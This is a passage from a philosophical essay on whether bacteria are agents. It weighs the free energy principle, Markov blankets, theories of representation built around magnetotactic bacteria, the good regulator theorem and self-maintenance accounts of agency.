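Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, suggest another reply, although they do not discuss this case. They hold that an organism need not contain a model of its environment, because its whole body is one. A fish's body, for example, reflects the way water flows. The imagined bacterium would likewise be a model of its one unchanging environment. They also describe complete predictability as the ultimate aim of active inference, and give the example of the sea squirt, which digests its brain after attaching to a suitable spot.

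This reply keeps the bacterium within the theory but drops the claim that persistence requires learning. It also weakens the meaning of "model". A pebble's smooth shape reflects the stream that rounded it, but few people would call the pebble a model of the stream in any sense that matters for agency.

### Two uses of Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical models drawn as networks. A variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and any other variables that directly influence that second group. Once we know the values of the variables in the blanket, no other variable in the network helps us predict the first.

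We can draw a simplified version of chemotaxis as a chain from attractant to receptor to CheA to CheY to motor. The Markov blanket of CheY is then CheA and the motor. This blanket is useful for calculation, but few people would conclude from it that the motor is part of CheY's boundary or that CheY is an agent.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets" and distinguishes them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment. It argues that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but settle few philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets could settle more only with strong extra assumptions. It also argues that many writers on the free energy principle confuse the two.

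Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the distinction is helpful but think it is too sharp. They propose a continuum from blankets that are only tools to blankets that really exist. Even so, the claim that a bacterium is an agent because it has a blanket requires a blanket near the real end of the continuum, and the mathematics alone does not show that the bacterium has one. Friston is more cautious in later work with Beni, which warns against treating features of these models as literal features of the systems they describe.

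### Gaps in the derivation

The mathematics also has problems. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The causal definition requires that internal and external states do not act on each other directly, while the statistical definition requires that they are independent given the blanket's present state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

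One example has four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. The internal and external variables do not act on each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket, are known. This correlation remains because the blanket's past states affected both variables, and its present state does not fully reveal what those past states were.

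A second problem is that Friston's argument does not show that persisting systems have correct beliefs. He argued that changes in the internal state do not affect the divergence between the belief and the exact posterior, and concluded that the divergence was at its minimum and the belief was correct. But a divergence that never changes need not be at its minimum. In the two-patch example, a cell whose divergence was always 0.511 nats would meet the condition and still always be wrong. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large, and others in which no suitable belief exists.

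Later versions of the principle attach the belief to the most probable internal state given the blanket state, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to these versions. But the most probable internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why the inside of the cell should count as holding the belief. Biehl and colleagues also show that the assumptions of one later version prevent sensory states from acting directly on internal states, so "sensory" is an odd name.

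These critics leave open whether someone could repair the derivation, and they do not object to models that simply assume that an agent minimises free energy.

### How many systems meet the conditions?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often the assumptions hold in some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply. In these systems, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables plus random noise, and the links between variables are weak.

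Most of these systems have no exact Markov blanket in the statistical sense, unless the strengths of the links happen to cancel out. The derivation also assumes that certain circulating flows do not cross the boundary. In the systems studied, this generally requires neighbouring parts to affect each other equally strongly, which is rare in living things. For example, sugar strongly affects a bacterium's receptors, but the receptors barely affect the sugar.

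Aguilera and colleagues found that, even in systems that meet these conditions, the derivation describes only a system's average behaviour across all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state. What the system does on one occasion also depends on how it reached that state. Suppose two *E. coli* cells have the same amount of attractant on their receptors, but one has come from richer water and the other from poorer. The first is more likely to tumble and the second to keep running, so the average of their behaviour doesn't describe either cell.

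Some defenders had already said that the principle describes behaviour only on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply with a comparison to evolution. Even if a population maximises its fitness on average, we can infer little from that about what any individual organism will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about these averages, but argue that the critics misunderstood how surprisal relates to free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022) concedes more in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepting that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for some simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths (whole histories rather than momentary states) would apply much more widely.

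The version based on states applies to too few living things. Using paths instead would remove the leftover correlation in Biehl and colleagues' example. If the inside and outside of a system were independent at the start and interact only through its boundary, the boundary's full history accounts for any correlation between them. But this is true of any boundary that carries all the interaction between two sides, including the surface of a rock, so the version based on paths seems likely to include too many non-living things.

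### Does looking further ahead make something an agent?

Several defenders of the principle accept that it applies to more than agents and have tried to add a condition for agency. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the term "mere active inference" to describe two pendulum clocks hanging from a beam, which acts as a Markov blanket between them. Once the clocks are in step, an observer can work out the motion of one from the other. In their account, autonomous systems instead perform "adaptive active inference", using a model of what would follow from different actions to choose the action with the lowest expected free energy.

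Beni and Friston make a similar proposal in terms of temporal depth, which is how far a system's model extends into the past and future. The model has to include the results of actions the system might not take. A woman who adds cold milk to her tea because she expects it to burn her has such a model. The tea also moves towards a definite end, room temperature, but it has no expectations about what would happen if it did something else. They say the same of evolution by natural selection.

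This condition excludes the clocks and the tea, which is an improvement. But the two papers, both of which Friston co-wrote, seem to disagree about bacteria. Kirchhoff and colleagues think every organism needs a model with temporal depth to keep its internal conditions within safe limits, while Beni and Friston say a single cell may lack advanced agency.

The argument for including every organism is weak. A thermostat keeps a room within limits without comparing options. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a land animal that has to avoid falling into a river. They suggest that if such animals drown, natural selection will leave descendants that expect not to be in water. But the descendants could have a reflex to turn away from wet ground, and would not need to consider what would happen if they jumped in.

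*E. coli* appears to lack temporal depth, since it has no known step for comparing possible actions. Beni and Friston would still grant it a basic form of goal-directedness, but they grant the same to a cooling cup of tea. Requiring temporal depth is therefore more useful for identifying planners than for explaining how a bacterium differs from a cup of tea. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) objects to the whole approach because it reduces autonomy to a stability shared by "pendulums and people alike", when only organisms produce themselves.

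### Newer formal proposals

Temporal depth is a property of a model, so it matters whether the model belongs to the system or to the person describing it. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that an observer can describe a simple feedback device as performing Bayesian inference even if the device contains no such model. They therefore look for agency in a loop within the system, in which the system compresses the detailed states of its parts into a few large-scale variables, and these variables then limit what the parts do next.

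On their account, agency involves two gaps. The internal gap is between the state the system anticipates and the state that follows. The external gap is between how the system works and the observer's model of it. One of their examples is a bacterium that normally swims towards sugars and amino acids but swims away when their concentration becomes harmful. They interpret the reversal as a correction the cell makes when conditions differ from what it anticipated.

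A simpler explanation is that the cell also responds to the acidity or salt balance that makes the high concentration harmful, and so turns back without anticipating anything. To show an internal gap, researchers would have to find the anticipated state in the cell's chemistry and measure how far the actual state differs from it. The external gap is harder to defend as part of a definition, because it shrinks as the observer's model improves. A bacterium would then seem to become less of an agent as biologists learned more about it.

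Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, a paper on AI safety, defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity leads a system towards situations that its model predicts badly, so that it can improve the model. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a series of actions can carry to the system's later sensor states:

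max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ)

Here *A*ⁿ is a series of *n* actions, *S*ₜ₊ₙ is the sensor state after them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. *E. coli* has some empowerment, because whether it runs or tumbles affects what its receptors detect next. A thermostat connected to a heater has some too. But nobody has shown that *E. coli* seeks out situations it predicts badly. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight curiosity gets, and Kapelko does not specify the weights.

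The formula also needs correcting. Kapelko describes agents as maximising empowerment, but adds empowerment to a total that agents are supposed to minimise. If that term has a positive weight, an agent would try to have as little influence as possible over what it senses. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

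## Does a bacterium represent anything?

Under the free energy principle, a cell's "belief" is a set of probabilities that an observer associates with the cell's internal states. On an older and stricter view, an agent must have its own representations, which can represent things correctly or incorrectly.

The stricter view comes from thinking about people. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to treat intentional human action as the standard case, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. In that case, a person acts because of a desire, which represents the goal, and a belief, which represents a way of reaching it. Someone who goes to the kitchen for milk wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge.

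There is also an argument that every agent must represent its goals. A goal lies in the future and may never come about, so it can't cause what happens now. Someone who goes to the kitchen for milk may find that it has run out, so the milk itself can't explain the trip. Something that already exists, such as a state of the person's brain, has to stand for the milk. By the same reasoning, a bacterium swims in order to reach sugar only if some state of the cell stands for sugar or for reaching it.

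### Correlation and error

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation. By that standard, carrying information is not enough. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent it. If the smoke comes from a stage machine, whoever infers a fire makes the mistake.

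It is hard to say what gives a state this capacity. Suppose a thought represents whatever causes it, and Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. Both cats and small foxes can cause her thought, so it must mean "a cat or a small fox", which makes it correct. The same reasoning would make any other mistaken thought correct. A theory of representation therefore has to distinguish the causes a state is supposed to have from its other causes.

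Most attempts to explain how a simple organism could misrepresent something rely on biological function. On the usual account, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. The pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, even in someone whose damaged gland secretes none. Similarly, a state whose function is to carry certain information can fail to carry it, and that failure is an error.

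This makes representation depend on history. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would have no functions in this sense and would represent nothing, even if it swam exactly like a natural bacterium.

### The bacterium with a compass

Magnetotactic bacteria contain chains of magnetosomes, which are tiny crystals of magnetic minerals wrapped in membranes. Like a compass needle, the chain lines up with the Earth's magnetic field, and it turns the cell with it even if the cell is dead. In the Northern Hemisphere the field lines slope downwards towards the north, so a living cell that swims north along them reaches the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains. The mud contains little oxygen, and the oxygen levels near the surface are toxic to these bacteria.

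The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986 while looking for a mistake that occurs in nature without any human interpreter. If someone holds a bar magnet near the water so that the field is reversed, the cells swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. They seem to have misrepresented the direction of safety. But whether they have done so depends on what the magnetosomes represent, and there are at least three candidates:

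| What the state represents | In a northern pond | Near the reversed magnet | After a move to a southern pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| The direction of geomagnetic north | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| The direction of the local magnetic field | Correct | Correct | Correct |

For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of one given the state and suitable background conditions. Indication can't be false, so he defined a representation as a state with the *function* of indicating something. But the magnetosomes could have any of the three functions in the table, because selection favoured cells that followed the local field, and by doing so followed geomagnetic north and reached oxygen-poor water. Dretske concluded that the bacterium is not a clear case of error.

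Giving the cell another sensor would not settle what its state represents. If it could also detect dim light, its state might represent "magnetic north or dim light", and the bar magnet would still not make it wrong. Dretske's solution was to require learning. An organism that can learn any number of new signs for the same thing has no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead. A dog can learn that a bell, a rattling tin or an opening cupboard means food, and these signs have the food in common.

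No one has shown that magnetotactic bacteria can do this. Even in *E. coli*, selection was enough to produce the link between warmth and low oxygen, without individual cells having to learn it.

The learning requirement seems too strict, because it also excludes representations that come from innate senses. Dretske later appeared to drop it for representation in general, but he still required learning for representations that can explain behaviour. Those are the ones that matter for agency, so even on his later view, the bacterium does not act because of what it represents.

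### Representation by use

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, doesn't think representation requires learning. She treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolved or learned to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger, even if many splashes are false alarms.

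In a magnetotactic bacterium, the magnetosomes are the producer and the swimming machinery is the consumer. Following the magnetic pull helped the cell's ancestors only when it led them away from oxygen. Millikan writes that the consumer needs only that "the pull be in the direction of oxygen-free water" (quoted in the blog post *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics*, 2007). The teaching notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* take the message to be roughly that this way leads away from the poisonous oxygen. On that reading, the first row of the table is correct, and the bar magnet causes a misrepresentation. Millikan does not conclude that bacteria have beliefs, because she thinks human beliefs have several further features.

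Her approach also allows the same signal to represent different things. A small, fast-moving image on a toad's retina represents a bug, because the toad snaps at it. Nearly the same image on a male hoverfly's retina represents a passing female.

Applying Millikan's theory requires knowing what a signal did for the organism's ancestors, and for magnetotactic bacteria this is less certain than usually assumed. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes south-seeking bacteria at Salt Pond, Massachusetts. In the Northern Hemisphere, a cell that swims south along the field lines moves upward. Either these bacteria regularly misrepresent the way to oxygen-poor water, or their magnets have some other use. Biologists need to establish which is true before anyone can use the theory to determine what the magnets represent.

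Karen Neander's theory gives a different answer even for ordinary magnetotactic bacteria. On her account, a sensory state represents what the sensory system was selected to respond to. A frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things whether or not they are nutritious, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's account, it represents food.

Neander allows a state to represent a distant thing through a nearer one, provided that responding to the nearer one is a means of responding to the distant one. Light from a fly meets this condition because it comes from the fly. But the magnetic field does not come from the mud, and pumping oxygen into the mud would not turn the magnetosomes. If we extend her theory to the bacterium, the last row of the table is correct and the bar magnet causes no error. A damaged magnetosome chain that pointed the wrong way might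 still cause an error.

Millikan's answer fits the bacterium's way of life better, but it doesn't support the claim that agents need representations to have goals. She has to establish what the swimming is for before she can say what the magnetosomes represent. Her account therefore uses the purpose to explain the representation, so if the bacterium has a goal, that goal doesn't depend on what the magnetosomes represent.

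Real magnetotactic bacteria also depend less on magnetism than the version philosophers describe. Saman Hussain, writing for Harvard's *Science in the News*, explains that when oxygen falls too low, the cells reverse their flagella and back up towards more oxygen. They can therefore use oxygen levels as well as magnetic fields to reach suitable water.

This matters for the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who looks for representations in systems that reach the same outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Shea also requires that selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised the outcome, and that parts of the mechanism correlate with the environment or relate to it in some other useful way. There seems to be a good case that the bacteria meet all these requirements. But the range of inputs can be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a plant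 that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light is minimally robust in Shea's sense. Some critics think his requirements are too weak.

### Fodor's line and Burge's

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on mental representations. An opponent could object that if people have representations because they respond selectively to things, then so do paramecia (single-celled pond organisms) and perhaps even paper clips. In a 1986 paper, Fodor tried to answer this objection by distinguishing two kinds of property.

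Fodor argued that a creature needs representations only if it can respond to properties that figure in no law of nature, such as being a crumpled shirt. A simple mechanism can respond to brightness, temperature or chemical concentration because a law connects each of these properties with a change in the mechanism. There is no receptor for crumpled shirts, so a creature that picks them out must infer from other evidence that it has found one. On Fodor's view, the magnetotactic bacterium doesn't need representations, because the properties it responds to, magnetic direction and oxygen concentration, both figure in laws.

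One objection is that Fodor's test is circular. A crumpled shirt affects a person's eyes only through light, so we could in principle explain the person's response by the light's brightness and colour. We could insist that the person is responding to the shirt only if we already knew that the explanation involves a representation. This is a good objection to using the test to discover which creatures have representations, but it gives no reason to think that bacteria have any, since nobody needs a property like "crumpled shirt" to explain how they swim.

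The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that representation begins with perception. Perceivers have what psychologists call constancies, capacities to keep track of the same thing while the stimulation from it changes. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) illustrates this with a tiger stalking a deer. The image of the deer grows as the tiger approaches and changes colour with the light, but the tiger still perceives a deer of the same size and colour. The magnetotactic bacterium has no such constancies. It responds to the magnetic field at its own position, which Burge calls registering information.

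Burge objects mainly that theories like Dretske's make representation trivial. Calling the bacterium accurate when it points towards oxygen-poor water explains nothing beyond what we already know about its sensitivity to magnetism and the biological use of that sensitivity. De Sá Pereira agrees about bacteria and asks whether a dog's saliva represents food.

Dretske answered by comparing the bacterium to a speedometer, which represents a car's speed although it responds only to the rotation of the axle. If the owner fits larger tyres, the device needs recalibrating, but it still represents speed. The bacterium could likewise represent oxygen-poor water by responding to magnetism. The comparison is of limited help, because engineers made the speedometer to show speed and printed the units on the dial. Without that purpose and those units, we would again have to choose whether it represents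 speed or rotation.

Burge also argues that accuracy is different from practical success. An animal that flees from shadows often misrepresents them as predators, yet fleeing may keep it alive. Its perception can therefore be false without causing harm. For the bacterium at the bar magnet, however, the only sign of error is that it ends up in the wrong water, so calling this a misrepresentation adds little to saying that its swimming failed.

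Burge still counts simple organisms as agents. A review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as accepting an anatomical continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, though he treats perception as a distinct psychological kind. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), Burge argues that agency starts earlier than perception. On his account, primitive agency is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour, and it requires no representation. A paramecium can therefore act by swimming, but its digestion is only a process inside it.

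Burge's account fits ordinary judgements well, but the word "central" needs explaining. If it refers to a control centre such as a cell nucleus, bacteria do not qualify, because they have no nucleus. If it means only that the behaviour involves the organism as a whole, *E. coli* has a better claim, although a short chain of proteins controls its tumbling. The account also needs a reply to the opening argument about absent goals. One possible reply is that the swimming has a biological function, and that a function can exist even when the organism fails to fulfil it.

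### Fulda's middle way

In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) traces much of the trouble to the assumption that agency requires cognition, which forces a choice between treating bacteria as mere automata and crediting them with full cognition. Fulda rejects both options because bacteria adapt too well to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognitive agents have. Someone deciding where to eat can take account of a friend's allergy, a train strike or a rumour about the chef, and no list could cover everything that might be relevant. The cues that affect a bacterium's swimming are far more limited.

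Fulda avoids this problem by defining agency as an organism's capacity to respond to affordances through its overall behaviour. Affordances are the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a particular animal, whether good or bad. A thin branch, for example, offers a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow. On this definition, agency comes in degrees, and bacteria rank near the bottom as "adaptive agents" that are not cognitive agents.

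But the word "affords" may bring the goal back in, because a sugar gradient is an opportunity only for something that has a use for sugar. If an affordance is whatever helps an organism reach its goals, the definition assumes the goals it was supposed to explain. If an affordance is whatever the environment makes physically possible, then a slope affords rolling to a rock, and a rock that rolls down it meets the definition.

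Defining affordances by biological benefit avoids both problems, but it fits Julius Adler's experiments badly. His cells responded to particular molecules, not to whether those molecules could feed them.

A defender of Fulda's account could identify goals from behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns, and its goal is the outcome that all these movements would bring about. This definition is not circular and requires no representation. But it would also give a thermostat a goal, since a thermostat turns its heater on or off as needed to reach the same temperature, and Adler's mutants would have the goal of reaching galactose they could not use. Fulda's account explains how agency could exist without cognition, but it doesn't yet provide a way to tell a bacterium's goals from a thermostat's.

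### The good regulator theorem

Another argument for representation is that if a system reliably keeps conditions as they should be, perhaps it must contain a model of what it controls. People often cite a theorem in support of this, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's response and *Z* the outcome, which depends only on *S* and *R*. The regulator's policy gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy *H*(*Z*) as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same state:

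*R* = *h*(*S*)

where *h* is a function. They call such a regulator a model of the system because each state of the system has a matching response.

To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore uses two responses to the same state only if both lead to the same outcome, in which case one of them is unnecessary.

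A room starts cold half the time and warm half the time. With the heater on, a cold room ends at 20 degrees and a warm one at 30. With the heater off, they end at 10 and 20. Switching the heater on or off at random gives three possible final temperatures, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Turning it on when the room is cold and off when it is warm always gives 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. The heater's state then corresponds to the room's starting state, and the theorem means only this correspondence by "model".

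A cooler powerful enough to bring the room to 5 degrees from any starting temperature would also reduce the entropy to zero if it were left on all the time. Its response would never change and would carry no information about the room, but a constant is still a function of *S*, so the cooler would count as a model too. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a comfortable 20 degrees from a cold 5.

We can learn little about *E. coli* from the theorem. It concerns optimal regulators whose responses can depend on the system's exact state, whereas the cell loses most of the available information and tumbles partly at random. Even if the cell met the theorem's conditions, we could conclude only that its responses matched its circumstances, not that anything inside it could be mistaken.

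### Does a thermostat contain a model?

Two participants in an online discussion of agency disagreed about what the theorem implies for a thermostat. One thought that a thermostat has an implicit model in its structure, because turning on the heat when the temperature falls below the set point is appropriate only if heaters warm rooms. Engineers worked this out in advance and built the result into the device. On this view, evolution did the same for an amoeba's gene network.

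The other participant replied that the engineers, not the thermostat, have a model. The engineers can tell us what the heater does, but if we inspect the thermostat we find only a comparison and a switch. Some controllers do contain models. An automatic anti-aircraft gun might or might not contain one, and we would have to look inside it to find out.

The sceptic has the better case if the question is about representation. A rule can suit the world without describing it, just as a key can fit a lock without containing a description of the lock that could be false. The believer could reply that a badly cut key is "wrong" about its lock, but by that standard every tool contains a model of whatever it is used on.

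The sceptic's test gives a mixed result for *E. coli*. The cell's methyl groups record the recent concentration, and biochemists can measure that record separately from the motors it affects. Nobody has found a comparable part that represents the effects of running or tumbling. The evidence that the cell has a memory of its surroundings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a model of how its actions change them.

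### A theorem about general agents

A more recent theorem reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger premises. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment is a Markov process, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, and that the agent observes this state fully. They also assume that the agent's policy takes a goal as an input and does nearly as well as the best possible policy for each goal in a large set.

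The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the agent can pursue either of two goals: at most *k* successes in ten tries, or more than *k*. It signals its choice with its first move. If *k* is 6, the first goal has a 35 per cent chance of being met, so a capable agent chooses the second. If *k* is 7, that chance rises to 62 per cent, and the agent switches to the first. An observer can infer from the switch that the action succeeds about seven times in ten, without looking inside the agent.

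The depth of a goal is roughly the number of steps an agent has to plan for. If an agent can achieve all goals up to depth *n*, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the error takes goals four times as deep.

*E. coli* does not meet the premise about goals. It has no input through which anyone could give it a goal, such as reaching a poor patch, or visiting a rich patch twice and then leaving. Changing the chemicals around it changes its observations but not its goal. We can therefore record only one fixed policy, which shows that running tends to be better than tumbling while the concentration rises, but not the probability of each result. Richens and colleagues point out that their method needs both a policy and a goal to find the model, and although we know the bacterium's policy, its goal is still disputed.

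The bacterium also can't observe its whole environment, but this matters less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with the same limitation, and to some that are less general than the original theorem requires. These agents still have to pursue more than one goal on request.

A bacterium that fails the theorem's premise may still have a model, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. "Contain" is also weaker here than it sounds. The theorem establishes that someone could reconstruct the environment from the agent's policy, but not that the agent has a separate part that stores the model.

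### How much modelling is enough?

Definitions of agency or cognition based on models set very different thresholds. *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, sets one of the lowest. It defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming information into categories is enough for a model. The system must also have some internal organisation and more than one degree of freedom, meaning more than one way its state can vary.

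On this definition, *E. coli* is clearly an agent, and so is a group of four electrons with the right structure. Even a single electron may qualify, because it could sort its interactions using its position and spin. Barzegar and colleagues accept that this is counterintuitive. They also make agency depend on how we describe a system, so an atom can be an agent if we treat it as a collection of particles but not if we treat it as a single thing.

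They want to avoid counting every physical system as an agent, and they exclude anything without parts. But it is hard to see what excludes a boulder, since the traces of past weather in its middle affect how much heat it later gives off. Requiring the boulder to organise this information may not exclude it, because they also say that a body can serve as the modelling element if its activities vary with outside stimuli, and the boulder's temperature does that. They also don't explain what it would mean for an electron to miscategorise an interaction, and without that explanation the minimal model is only a correlate that has later effects.

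Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, set a much higher threshold, though for cognition rather than agency. They compare three imaginary creatures that use active inference. The simplest resembles *E. coli*. It "expects" its receptors to be full of attractant and registers an error when they are not. It runs if the error is smaller than on the previous cycle and tumbles if the error is larger. They describe it as "locked in a perpetual present", with no map, no record of earlier journeys and no way to tell a real decline in food from a brief fluctuation.

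That phrase slightly understates what even the imaginary creature does, since it has to retain something from the previous cycle to make the comparison. Real *E. coli* retains more, because it averages over several seconds. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that their creature is simpler than the real one, but a few seconds of memory would not meet their threshold either.

The second creature has an internal daily clock. Cold nights make the water thicker, so swimming takes more energy, and the creature learns to do its energy-intensive chemistry during the warmer hours. It becomes active at its usual time even on an unusually cold morning, so its behaviour depends on an expectation about the day and not just on the current temperature.

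For Corcoran and colleagues, cognition begins when a creature can detach itself from the present and consider actions it never takes. Only the third creature meets this standard, because it has the temporal depth that Beni and Friston use to distinguish more advanced agents.

The two thresholds are more alike than they first appear. Barzegar and colleagues also rank agents by the complexity of their models, and they place systems that simulate situations they have never encountered near the top. The disagreement is over where on this scale something important begins. A bacterium and a thermostat both sort their inputs and use the result, and neither is known to compare possible futures, so neither threshold separates them.

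The cyanobacterium and its clock may be the most useful of the three examples for deciding whether a cell can represent something. The clock can keep running without the daylight it normally tracks, whereas a magnetosome chain always follows the field around it. In constant light, the clock can still lead the cell to prepare for a night that does not come. The cell then has an internal state that selection has shaped to match the time of day and that guides what the cell does, but the state is wrong. Burge could still call this registering information, because the cell perceives nothing. But the error is in the cell's timing and exists before any harm results, and we can't say the same of the bacterium at the bar magnet.

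## Is self-maintenance what makes a cell an agent?

A cyanobacterium whose clock is wrong prepares for night at the wrong time. Under the definition of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, this mistake matters to the cell because the cell must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some events help it and others harm it regardless of what an observer wants. If this is right, the need to keep existing provides the goal that measures of prediction lacked and that Millikan's theory of representation had to assume.

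### The three conditions

The definition has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of the interaction.
- Normativity: the interaction serves norms that come from the system itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues draw an agent's boundary around a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. They don't let an observer draw the boundary, because the observer is also an agent and someone else would have to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end.

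An agent is a self-sustaining network that changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep the network going. Its norms come from the ways it can fail. A cell can fail to replace its membrane, for example, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of gravity.

### Being the source of an action

A system can be the source of its behaviour even when most of the energy comes from elsewhere. A gliding bird gets nearly all its motion from the wind and contributes only small wing movements, but gliding to a perch is still something the bird does. This counts against explaining the source of a behaviour by what supplies its energy, although that explanation does distinguish a bacterium that swims using its own energy from one that drifts in a current.

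Another way is to look for statistical causes by checking whether changes in the system precede and help predict changes in its surroundings. A person diving off a cliff into the sea is a counterexample. Except for a split second at the start, the dive looks much like an accidental fall, because gravity and air resistance dominate both. Statistics could distinguish them only with a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

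Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the conditions under which they interact:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetric between the system and its environment. The third adds an asymmetry, since at certain times the system changes some of the conditions and the environment typically does not. The diver uses muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and the motion that follows is determined by physics. The bird also changes the conditions when it tilts a wing.

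Modulation handles both examples, but it isn't fully objective. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable. A thermostat modulates its interaction with the room if its switch is treated as a condition, but not if the switch is treated as a variable. The definition excludes the thermostat either way, because it doesn't build itself and the temperature it maintains is not a norm of its own.

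### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
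| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas has no boundary except the walls of its container. In osmosis, water crosses the cell membrane because the concentrations on either side differ, and the cell does nothing to regulate the flow. A tremor comes from the person's own nerves and muscles but serves no norm. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it.

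These verdicts apply to particular interactions. A kitten could be an agent when it cries until its mother comes, even though it is not one while it lies there being warmed. This seems sensible, and it means we don't have to decide whether a kitten is an agent in general.

Self-maintenance is less convincing as the source of every norm. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. The journey is as clear a case of action as any, yet it helps to kill the salmon. Okasha's account can explain the journey because it takes the goal to be fitness. Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial reply, since they also allow norms that come from maintaining a habit or a pattern of brain activity, but a salmon that spawns only once has no habit of spawning to maintain.

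### Related criteria

Kauffman's definition, based on a work cycle, is similar, but it also requires reproduction. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno instead look for a chemical system that actively controls its own boundary conditions to maintain itself. Their simplest example is a cell that pumps ions across its membrane against the direction they would otherwise flow.

In later work with Matteo Mossio, Moreno describes an organism as a "closure of constraints". A constraint is a part that channels a process, as a membrane channels diffusion. Closure means that the constraints produce and maintain one another. On this account, agency is the part of this organisation that deals with the environment.

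Fulda thinks this approach gives agency a place among physical causes but doesn't show that explanations need it. Once biologists have described the closed network and its effects, it is unclear what calling the cell an agent adds. Fulda proposes first identifying agents by their goal-directed behaviour, then using closure to explain how a physical system can behave that way.

### Does chemotaxis depend on metabolism?

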